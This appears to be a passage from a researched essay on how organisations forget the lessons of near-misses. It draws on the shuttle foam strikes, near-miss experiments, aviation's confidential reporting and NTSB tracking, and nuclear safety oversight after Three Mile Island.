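The timing suggests that budget cuts and the Node 2 deadline were not the original reason NASA came to accept foam damage. NASA closed the first ramp anomaly in 1983 by repairing the tiles, and by the summer of 1992 one of its offices was calling foam damage an accepted risk. The deepest staff cuts came later, and the Node 2 deadline later still. Pressure in general could still have contributed, because NASA was never free of it while dealing with foam. The Rogers Commission gave a chapter of its report to the production pressures of the 1980s.

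Schedule pressure alone cannot explain why NASA kept flying the shuttle despite foam strikes, because managers grounded it for another fault under the same pressure. When engineers found cracked parts in the shuttle's propellant lines, managers stopped launches, even though the delays used up the spare time before the Node 2 deadline. They had always classed cracks of that kind as a threat to the vehicle, but had spent twenty years treating foam as a lesser problem.

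Schedule pressure explains the events of October 2002 better than gradual normalisation does. For the first time, managers declined to declare an anomaly after a major debris strike. Gradual normalisation would not predict such a sudden break, least of all after a large and damaging loss of foam. But if the next flight had slipped beyond early December, the space station's crew would have passed their 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Most likely, managers wanted to dismiss the foam strike because of these deadlines, and precedent made it easy to do so.

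The board also blames both, but its comparison of the two accidents does not independently test Vaughan's theory, because she worked for the board and helped write the comparison. The two cases also come from one agency, and both ended in disaster. The shuttle flew with many tolerated faults that never hurt anyone, and nobody opens an inquiry into those. Without knowing how many there were, we cannot tell how often normalisation leads to an accident and how often it is just engineers correctly learning that a rule was too strict.

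### Experiments on near-misses

Experiments avoid some of these problems because everyone faces the same danger and only the history differs. Dillon and Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People judged the manager who escaped failure by luck about as favorably as the manager who succeeded, and far more favorably than the one who failed.

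In another experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants drove an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to continue with a severe sandstorm on the way. Everyone saw the same failure data, which put the chance that the storm would wreck a wheel at 40%. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. The near-miss group could repeat the 40% figure correctly, but they felt safer than it implied.

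Whether this was a mistake depends on how much people should have trusted the figure. If the risk really was 40%, earlier luck was irrelevant. If the figure was only an estimate, several safe passages were some reason to lower it, though hardly enough to justify such a large difference. Shuttle managers had no reliable figure for the danger of foam, which made it even easier for them to treat luck as evidence.

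Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the work to natural hazards in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. People who learned of earlier near-misses were less inclined to protect themselves from the next storm. According to Newswise, a research news service, the effect appeared in risk experts as well as the general public, so training in risk is probably not enough to prevent it.

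The effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. In an overview for PreventionWeb, Dillon separates "resilient" near-misses, after which people think the system can withstand the hazard, from "vulnerable" ones, after which they think it nearly failed. In the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, only vulnerable near-misses made people more careful. Calling foam damage a "turnaround issue" presented it as proof of resilience, whereas the commander described the missing tile in 1988, a very similar event, as a narrow escape.

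Evidence from real hurricanes is thinner and less consistent. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, telephoned 871 Florida residents in the five days when forecasters expected the storm to strike, and questioned 255 of them again some months after it missed. Their worry about flooding had fallen, as it naturally would once the storm had gone. To show a near-miss effect, worry would have to fall below its level before the threat, which nobody had measured, or below that of similar people whom Dorian never threatened. The sample was also older and better educated than the coastal population, and only 12% of those contacted took part in the first survey.

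A 1998 study by Dow and Cutter, which Dillon discusses in the overview, found no sign that earlier false alarms made people less willing to evacuate from real hurricanes. That counts against a simple version of the effect, as does the behavior of the people of Simeulue, who still run uphill after many false alarms. People may treat a warning that came to nothing differently from a danger they chose to face and survived, and shuttle managers chose to face a danger each time they cleared a launch.

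The main experiments come from one small group of researchers, and most of the choices in them were hypothetical. They give good reason to describe a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened. But they measured decisions soon after people had read about the near-miss, so they provide no evidence on how long the extra caution lasts.

### Rates of organisational forgetting

Economists have measured how fast organisations forget, but mostly for production skill, not caution. A factory usually needs fewer hours of work per unit as it gains experience. If it forgets, old experience should help less than recent experience. Researchers describe this with a stock of knowledge, K, which changes each month according to

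K(this month) = λ · K(last month) + q

where q is the month's output and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the factory forgets nothing and K is simply its total output so far. The half-life in months is

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated that American shipyards building Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War kept only about 75% of their knowledge from month to month. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that Lockheed lost about 39% of its knowledge a year while producing the TriStar airliner, equivalent to keeping about 96% a month.

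| Share kept each month | Left after a year without production | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (Argote and colleagues, ships) | 3% | 2.4 months |
| 96% (Benkard, aircraft) | 61% | 17 months |
| 98.1% (for comparison) | 79% | 3 years |
| 100% (no forgetting) | 100% | None |

With steady output, experience, K, levels off at q/(1 − λ). At the shipyards' rate, where λ is 0.75, that is only four months' worth of production, however long the yard has been open. At the aircraft rate, it is 25 months' worth.

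The shipyard figure is doubtful. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships that each yard built. The estimated rate of forgetting became much smaller and may well have been zero. The mix matters because a yard that switches to a ship that is harder to build slows down without having forgotten anything. Estimates for the same case therefore range from a half-life of under three months to no forgetting at all, depending on the data.

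Benkard also found that only part of Lockheed's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Organisations that keep replacing their products, as AI companies do, may therefore lose experience faster than a half-life measured on an unchanged product would suggest.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested how earlier successes and failures affected later launches at organisations that send vehicles into orbit. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and they forgot what they had learned from success more quickly, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) also reports. A failure usually brings an investigation and new hardware, which would help preserve its lessons. If managers count a near-miss as a success, as Dillon and Tinsley found people do, it probably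 brings neither.

Even the lessons of failure do not always reach the people who need them. After chafed wiring destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, the launch industry inspected its existing boosters, tested insulation and developed new tools to protect the wires. Twelve years later, a similar fault destroyed another rocket. The Space Review, an online magazine on spaceflight, attributes the second loss to the difficulty of applying the findings from one failure to other cases. Argote and colleagues found something similar in the shipyards. Those that opened late started out more productive than the early ones had, but did not seem to learn from other yards once they were running.

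All these models assume that knowledge is lost at a constant rate. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) instead propose a cycle in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, which they tested on pharmaceutical companies. After a serious error, a company focuses on safety. As the error recedes, its attention moves back to goals such as efficiency and innovation, which makes another serious error more likely, and that error restarts the cycle. On this account, the speed of forgetting depends on what else the organisation is trying to do. NASA's history fits, since the agency cut the shuttle's budget while building a space station, but two accidents seventeen years apart are too few to establish how long such a cycle lasts.

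## Aviation's confidential reports and accident investigations

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew members (Francis 2025, *The Legacy of TWA Flight 514*). The jet was flying at 7,000 feet when a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, but that minimum altitude applied only to a later part of the approach.

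Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. United heard about the near-miss through its anonymous safety programme and warned its own pilots, according to the accident report quoted in *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. A warning from United might have saved Flight 514, but several organisations had known for years that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach", and controllers were still using it.

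The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports, because people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds, opened on 15 April 1976. NASA was running this model system for aviation's near-misses while its own shuttle managers came to accept foam strikes.

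### What happens to a report

A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and descends too early but lands safely can report the incident to NASA online or by post. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else can also file reports.

The pilot has a personal reason to report the mistake. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

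- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to use the report itself against anyone, except for crimes and accidents. It can still act on what it learns from other sources. If radar shows the early descent, the FAA can open a case, and the pilot will then need proof of having filed a report. A recorded violation counts against the pilot for five years even if the FAA waives the penalty, so pilots can't rely on the waiver repeatedly. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

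Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days, according to the agency's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it. Otherwise the analysts combine it with any other reports of the same event and may phone the pilot to clarify details. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything in the text that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

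This protection makes the reports harder to check, because nobody can ask the pilot another question once NASA has returned the identification strip. NASA also does not verify what people tell it, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible. The alert is an "Alert Bulletin" if the hazard is urgent and a "For Your Information" notice otherwise. After one such notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. But NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert.

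Most reports do not lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Other pilots may still learn from the rest, because NASA publishes excerpts in CALLBACK, a free monthly bulletin it has produced since 1979. Analysts also add selected reports to a public database, which people have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006.

Like the false alarms on Simeulue, CALLBACK regularly reminds people of a danger without doing any damage. NASA counts more than 1.5 million reads a year, but that figure doesn't measure whether readers fly more carefully.

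### What the number of reports measures

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. In April 2026 it said that it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million since 1976. The total at the end of 2023 was about 2.07 million, so NASA has averaged at least 100,000 reports a year since then. It probably now receives between 100,000 and 120,000 a year.

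These counts don't measure how often incidents happen. They fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. They rose from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, while flying became much safer. People can now file online, and some airlines forward reports from their own systems. The waiver also gives pilots more reason to report a mistake that the FAA might notice than a hazard that broke no rule, so the reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong.

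The counts show that people have kept reporting for fifty years. If they reported because they remembered TWA 514, the numbers should have fallen as the pilots of 1974 retired. The crash is still commemorated, and nearly 300 people gathered near the site on the fiftieth anniversary, where the organisers unveiled a plaque to the victims. But a pilot can file a report without having heard of the crash, because the reason to report a mistake is the same today as it was in 1976.

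### Recommendations that stay on the books

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and some serious incidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, because an accident may expose failings in the work of the department, which includes the FAA.

After an investigation, the NTSB publishes the probable cause and addresses recommendations to organisations such as the FAA or a manufacturer. It can't force them to comply, but it classifies their responses in a public database. Staff assess each reply, and board members approve a classification such as "open, unacceptable response" or "closed, acceptable action". Staff also follow up with recipients by email and phone, which they did 138 times in 2025.

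The table shows how often recipients had done what the NTSB wanted by the time it closed a recommendation. The figures come from the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

| Recommendations closed | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of transport, since 1967 | Not given | Not given | 82% |
| All kinds of transport, 2025 | 113 | 12 | 90% |
| Aviation, 2025 | 17 | 8 | 68% |
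| Addressed to the FAA, 2025 | 9 | 6 | 60% |

These shares leave out recommendations that are still open, which probably include many of the ones recipients most dislike. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the FAA's response unacceptable on 60 open recommendations, four times the number of FAA recommendations it closed that year.

The FAA has still not fully adopted a recommendation on preserving cockpit audio. Most cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound and record over the rest. A crash usually stops the recorder, but after a near-miss the plane often flies on and the recorder erases the evidence. In July 2017, an Airbus A320 at San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and came down to about 100 feet before climbing away. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* cites this as a case where the loss of cockpit audio hampered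 investigators.

In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require 25-hour recorders in both new and existing airliners. The FAA adopted a rule for newly built aircraft in February 2026, more than seven years later. The recommendation for existing aircraft, which the NTSB renewed in 2024, remains open. The FAA has estimated that a requirement for existing aircraft could affect about 13,500 planes, so the agency may have been weighing the cost rather than forgetting the problem. Because the NTSB keeps a file on each recommendation, outsiders can check which explanation is more likely.

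A recommendation can also outlast public worry. In November 2001 an American Airlines jet crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after rapid rudder movements tore off its tail. The NTSB asked for a new design standard in 2004, and the FAA adopted one in November 2022. If we assume that worry about the crash halved every three years, less than 2% of the 2004 level would have remained by then. With any similar half-life, most of the worry would have gone long before the FAA acted.

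That does not prove that tracking led to the rule, since the FAA might have adopted it anyway. New accidents can also revive an old recommendation. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require charter operators to adopt safety management systems, which are routines for finding and reducing hazards. It repeated the request in its reports on seven fatal accidents, which killed 39 people, before the FAA issued the rule in 2024. The list kept the proposal available, but the FAA may have acted because of the deaths.

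The NTSB also stops tracking a recommendation after closing it, so its list would not show if a rule was later poorly enforced, as the smoking ban at King's Cross was.

In many countries, investigators do not publish their findings promptly. According to Flight Safety Foundation figures cited by the aviation magazine Airways, investigators had released final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and 41% of fatal ones. Some of the remaining investigations were probably still under way, but until they finish, other airlines have much less to learn from.

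### The collision over the Potomac

Both systems had been running for decades when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to the path of planes landing on one of the runways. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to act on data and repeated warnings of a growing risk of collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

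The FAA had the evidence, so collecting more reports would probably not have been enough. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), by the NTSB's chair, lists a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety failings of the FAA and the Army. It also describes how controllers came to rely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. This had worked so often that controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing, much as safe landings had reassured the shuttle's managers about foam.

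The accident brought faster action than the earlier warnings had. In March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and by its account the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. Progress on its other recommendations has been slower. By September 2026 the NTSB had judged 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable, as Ryan reported in *NTSB* (2026).

One of those 11 concerned ADS-B In, equipment that lets pilots receive the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB says it has supported the technology since 2008. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on requirements for it but were still discussing the provisions for military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The collision brought Congress close to a mandate in less than two years, after the NTSB's advice had not produced one in about 17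 years. Without that advice, however, Congress would have had no ready proposal to take up.

Nearly 22 months after the collision, a National Academies review found that hazardous gaps that had contributed to it were still there, as Daleo reported in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (2026).

### Which near-misses airlines learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines whether American airlines become safer after near-misses. It extends Dillon and Tinsley's earlier laboratory experiments on near-misses to real companies.

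Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). They improved after near-misses only when the danger was obvious. Airlines learned from near-misses such as fires on board and ice on the wings because both had caused accidents before, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). They tended to overlook types of events that had not yet caused an accident, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still.

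The result for other airlines' accidents is encouraging because it shows lessons spreading from one company to another, which did not happen with United's warning in 1974. Public investigations may be the reason, but crashes also get heavy news coverage, and the finding does not separate the effects of the two.

It is harder to say whether airlines were wrong to pass over the other near-misses. Some may be harmless, and an airline can't investigate everything with equal care. But if airlines wait until a hazard has caused an accident, near-miss reports can't help them prevent the first one. Foam strikes on the shuttle would have counted as harmless by this standard until 2003. Madsen suggests that airlines look especially at events the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become common, because normalisation of deviance would show up there.

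The study measures whether airlines learned, but not how long the lessons lasted, so it does not give a half-life. It does suggest that airlines learn little from many near-misses, and so have little to forget.

### Better aircraft and better training

American airlines have become very safe. Madsen and colleagues put the risk at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Reporting and investigation can't explain all of this, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* attributes the industry's safety to technology, operating practices, regulation and the professionalism of its workers. NASA itself calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

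The reports may have contributed to some of the other improvements. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight, and to the origins of the collision-avoidance system now fitted to airliners. If NASA is right, ASRS slowed forgetting mainly by helping to turn lessons into rules and equipment. But NASA is describing its own programme, and its account does not show how much the reports contributed.

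Comparing countries could help, because they adopted confidential reporting at different times. Britain started its system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. If reporting slows forgetting, the same kinds of accident should recur less often after each system began, compared with countries that did not yet have one. But most countries have so few airline accidents that even a large effect could be hard to detect.

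### Hospitals as a test

Railways, fire services and hospitals have adopted similar reporting systems, and some people want one for AI. Hospitals could be a good test of whether the idea works outside aviation, because a hospital can easily introduce a reporting form without the analysts, alerts and bulletins that support NASA's.

Health care has made little use of its near-misses. Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015), in *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety*, attribute this to a lack of reporting and the lack of a clear definition of a near-miss.

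Robert Wears, an emergency physician, argued in a discussion of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's book about airline safety, that health care may also have copied the wrong parts of aviation's system (summarised in The Hospitalist, 2016). *The invisible work of risk management*, in Risk and Regulation, describes the airline flight safety investigators who do much of the work in that system. Few of them ever examine wreckage, and one of their main jobs is to assess and investigate reports of minor incidents. A hospital that introduces a reporting form but employs nobody to investigate the reports has copied the easiest part of the system.

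Reports without follow-up probably achieve little. Even in aviation, the FAA failed to act on its warnings about helicopters near Reagan National, and staff who never see a result have less reason to file another report. But Van Spall and colleagues reviewed ways to improve reporting, and Wears discussed a book about airlines. Neither measured what happens in hospitals that collect reports and do nothing with them. A direct test would give some hospitals investigators who follow up each report and tell staff the outcome, leave similar hospitals with only the form, and compare how long staff keep reporting and how often the same errors recur.

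## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities, like airlines, once failed to pass on news of near-misses to one another. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. The valve was supposed to release steam when the pressure in the cooling system rose too high and then close, but cooling water kept escaping. A misleading gauge made it look as if there was too much water, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found and stopped the leak after about twenty minutes, before it damaged the core.

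On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the same signs and cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor was close to full power, the leak lasted more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation reached the public, so the accident was a near-miss for the people living nearby.

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed clearer instructions. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that heeding this warning could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at the company's reactors, and the company had not told its customers. When an engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in April 1978, Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply.

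Even if a warning had reached Three Mile Island, the staff might not have read it. The Kemeny Commission found that analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, and that the reports could then take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

The plant's owner had also failed to learn properly from its own near-miss. After the relief valve stuck open in 1978, the owner installed a control-room light that showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The light added to the operators' confusion in 1979.

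### Lessons that plants must act on

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the accident. They incorporated it before the Kemeny Commission published its report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO is a private non-profit funded by the utilities and separate from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

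The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes INPO's own account of its work. INPO membership requires plants to report the most urgent events within six working days and others within one to three months, whereas pilots choose whether to report to NASA's ASRS. INPO's staff assess how serious each event is and whether it could happen elsewhere, then send out the lessons in four levels of report. The lower two levels are for information only, while the upper two contain recommendations that every member must carry out.

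INPO later checks whether they have. A team of roughly 18 to 25 experts, many on loan from other utilities, fully reviews each plant, and a smaller team visits about two years later. The visitors watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies, check whether the plant's response to earlier recommendations has worked, and score the plant from 1 to 5.

If this system had existed in 1977, INPO could have told every utility with a similar reactor to retrain its operators, and its visiting teams could have watched a crew handle a stuck valve in a simulator. The lesson would not have depended on a busy training officer reading a memo. The visits also let INPO find out when a plant has followed a recommendation only on paper.

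INPO does let its attention lapse when a problem seems to be over. Main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, so in 2004 INPO began sending specialists to review them. It suspended the visits once performance improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 because generator systems were having problems again. This sequence took about twelve years and resembles the cycle that Haunschild and colleagues described in drug companies. Still, INPO did notice the recurrence, and moving the specialists to more urgent problems may have been sensible.

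### Peers, insurers and Peach Bottom

INPO tells a utility's chief executive the results of each visit in person. It can't fine the utility or shut down a reactor, but it can take a complaint to the board of directors or suspend the utility's membership. It also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the insurer the utilities jointly own, which checks them for problems that could affect whether a plant is insurable. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons INPO works. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of a utility, called the involvement of chief executives the key to INPO's success.

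Nuclear chief executives have good reason to care about one another's plants. A serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them, and American law requires every reactor owner to help pay for damage beyond the first layer of insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly this pressure can work. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. In a later review, INPO counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the head of the utility that nothing would improve until he personally admitted the need for change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning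 that operators had been sleeping on duty.

So INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the regulator stopped it. Peer pressure may work better at utilities whose leaders already want good marks, but outsiders can't count how often it succeeds because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. Confidentiality is part of its arrangement with plants, which might admit less if their scores were public. It also means that INPO has no equivalent of the NTSB's public file on each aviation recommendation.

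The regulator can also come to depend on INPO. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the NRC did not issue its own warning because INPO had already alerted the industry.

### A probability for every near-miss

The NRC keeps near-misses in view by calculating how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a 1978 review recommended studying such events, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, just after Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event or fault that could have led to a serious accident.

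One example shows how the scoring works. On 24 July 2024, the South Texas 1 reactor lost its electricity supply from the grid. It shut down automatically, and its emergency diesel generators and backup water pumps started. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the event a conditional core damage probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶. This means that once the grid supply had failed, there was a 1 in 250,000 chance that the remaining safeguards would also fail and the core would be damaged.

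The NRC gets such a figure from a computer model of the plant, which adds up many possible chains of failure. A single chain with invented numbers gives the idea. Suppose that after losing the grid, the core suffers damage only if three more things go wrong:

- All the diesel generators fail (1 chance in 2,500).
- The steam-driven water pump fails too (1 in 10).
- Nobody restores power in time (1 in 10).

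Multiplying these gives 1 in 250,000. If one diesel had been out for repair, and this had made the loss of all diesel power ten times as likely, the score would have risen to 1 in 25,000, even if the outcome had been just as harmless. The score measures how much protection was left, so a good outcome doesn't lower it. Shuttle managers, by contrast, took comfort from each safe landing.

The NRC also scores faults that never met an emergency. For these it uses the increase in the probability of core damage while the fault lasted:

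increase = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

At Susquehanna 1 in Pennsylvania, a diesel generator was inoperable for 96 days. If that had raised the yearly risk from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 (again, invented figures), the added risk over 96 days would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 10⁻⁶ to the risk, and calls the precursor "significant" if it adds at least 10⁻³.

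The threshold for events such as a loss of power can be higher, and it varies by plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana cut off part of the plant's power supply. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the South Texas event, but Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the NRC did not count it as a precursor. The number of precursors is therefore only a rough guide to the total risk. From 2015 to 2024 the NRC counted 74, and two of them made up about 65% of the risk.

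### Fewer shutdowns, and several possible reasons

American reactors have performed far better since the 1980s. The earlier figures in this table are approximate.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor | About 7 a year in 1980 | Fewer than 1 a year by the late 1990s |
| Events the NRC classed as significant, per reactor | Almost 1 a year in the late 1980s | Fewer than 1 every ten years by the late 1990s |
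| Share of possible output actually produced | 58% in 1985 | 88% in 2000, and above 90% by 2010 |
| Precursors in ten years, all reactors | 138 in an earlier decade | 74 in 2015–2024 |

Hunter reports that 74 precursors is the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. There was no significant trend within the decade, but diesel generator failures have become more common. They accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the record from 1990–1992, when the country had more reactors. The NRC infers from the lack of rising trends that its oversight remains effective. That is a generous reading, because precursors are so rare that a moderate increase over ten years could easily go undetected.

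INPO's supporters often credit it with the improvement. This is hard to check because INPO covers every American nuclear plant, leaving no comparison group. The timing also fits the claim poorly. Claims Journal notes that reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island. But output had been higher in 1978, before the accident led to long shutdowns for repairs and modifications. It was still below 60% in 1985, six years after INPO began, and most of the rise came in the 1990s.

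New plants also have early faults, which their owners gradually find and repair. Three Mile Island's damaged reactor had been in commercial service for only three months, and many other reactors were less than ten years old in 1980. Emergency shutdowns would have become rarer as these plants matured, even if no utility had learned anything from another. Comparing reactors at the same age could separate the two effects. If those that opened in 1985 had fewer shutdowns in their first five years than those that opened in 1975, the industry had learned something, or had at least built better reactors.

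Changes of ownership are another possible explanation. From 1999, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that ran several and earned money only when the reactors produced electricity. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that this raised output by about 10%, mainly by making outages fewer and shorter. But most of the decline in emergency shutdowns happened before 1999, so the sales can't explain much of it. Utilities may have started to improve earlier, though, because they expected competition. Some of the worst-performing plants also closed in the 1990s, which improved the average without making any other plant safer.

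INPO probably deserves part of the credit, since it gave utilities a way to copy one another's repairs and training, but nobody has shown how much. It is clearer that the improvement lasted, because emergency shutdowns stayed rare long after public alarm about Three Mile Island had faded. We would expect that if the lessons were by then part of training, procedures and equipment.

INPO still rates plants more strictly than the NRC does. The NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that just under 70% of INPO's stations, including some abroad, are in the group it watches least closely. Place also said that the industry had beaten INPO's target for reducing consequential events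 every year since 2020, but warned that new construction could distract the industry's leaders.

### The hole in the reactor lid

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near-miss, found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick was left to contain water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

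The industry already knew about this hazard. In 1987 workers found about 500 pounds of boric acid crystals on the reactor lid at Turkey Point in Florida. The following year the NRC told utilities to have a programme for finding and preventing corrosion from boric acid. Davis-Besse had one, but its staff did not clean the lid fully or inspect the metal under the deposits. Rust particles clogged air filters inside the reactor building so quickly that workers changed them every day or two, and managers came to treat this as routine maintenance. As with the smoking ban on the Underground, the rule remained, but people had stopped following it.

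After inspectors found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors in August 2001 to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then accepted a shutdown on 16 February. The NRC let the reactor keep running without knowing the state of its lid, partly because it regarded the owner as a good performer. The hole had been growing for years, so the extra weeks did not cause it.

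The precursor programme later put the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, and this was still the most recent "significant" precursor when an NRC report counted the 138 in the table. The score came too late to serve as a warning, because a model can only score faults that somebody has found. Until March 2002, the most dangerous condition in the American fleet added nothing to the programme's risk scores.

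INPO responded in 2003 by sending teams to look for leaks and corrosion at similar plants. It dropped the generator visits but has kept these, combining them with others and widening their scope. This lesson has lasted better, perhaps because the near-miss was much more frightening.

Enforcement also depends on the regulator carrying out its own routines. The NRC suspended part of its yearly self-assessment of reactor oversight for 2024 and 2025. The NRC (2026) rated itself red, the worst available rating, on whether it had completed its basic programme of inspections in 2025. One such year does not show that plants have become less safe, but physical inspection is how people found the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse.

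### Reviews every ten years

Many countries also require a periodic safety review of each plant, usually every ten years. European Union law has required one at least that often since 2014. The United States has no such requirement and relies on continuous inspection, with a separate review when an owner applies to run a reactor beyond its original 40-year licence. Like the Dutch dike assessments, the periodic reviews take place even if nobody is worried.

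The plant's operator carries out most of the review. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, divides it into 14 subjects, including the plant's design and present condition, ageing, accident calculations, outside hazards such as floods, experience at other plants, staffing and emergency plans. For each subject, specialists compare the plant with both modern standards and those in force when it opened. The operator then lists the shortcomings and proposes improvements with dates. The regulator checks this work and decides whether the plant may continue to run, and on what conditions.

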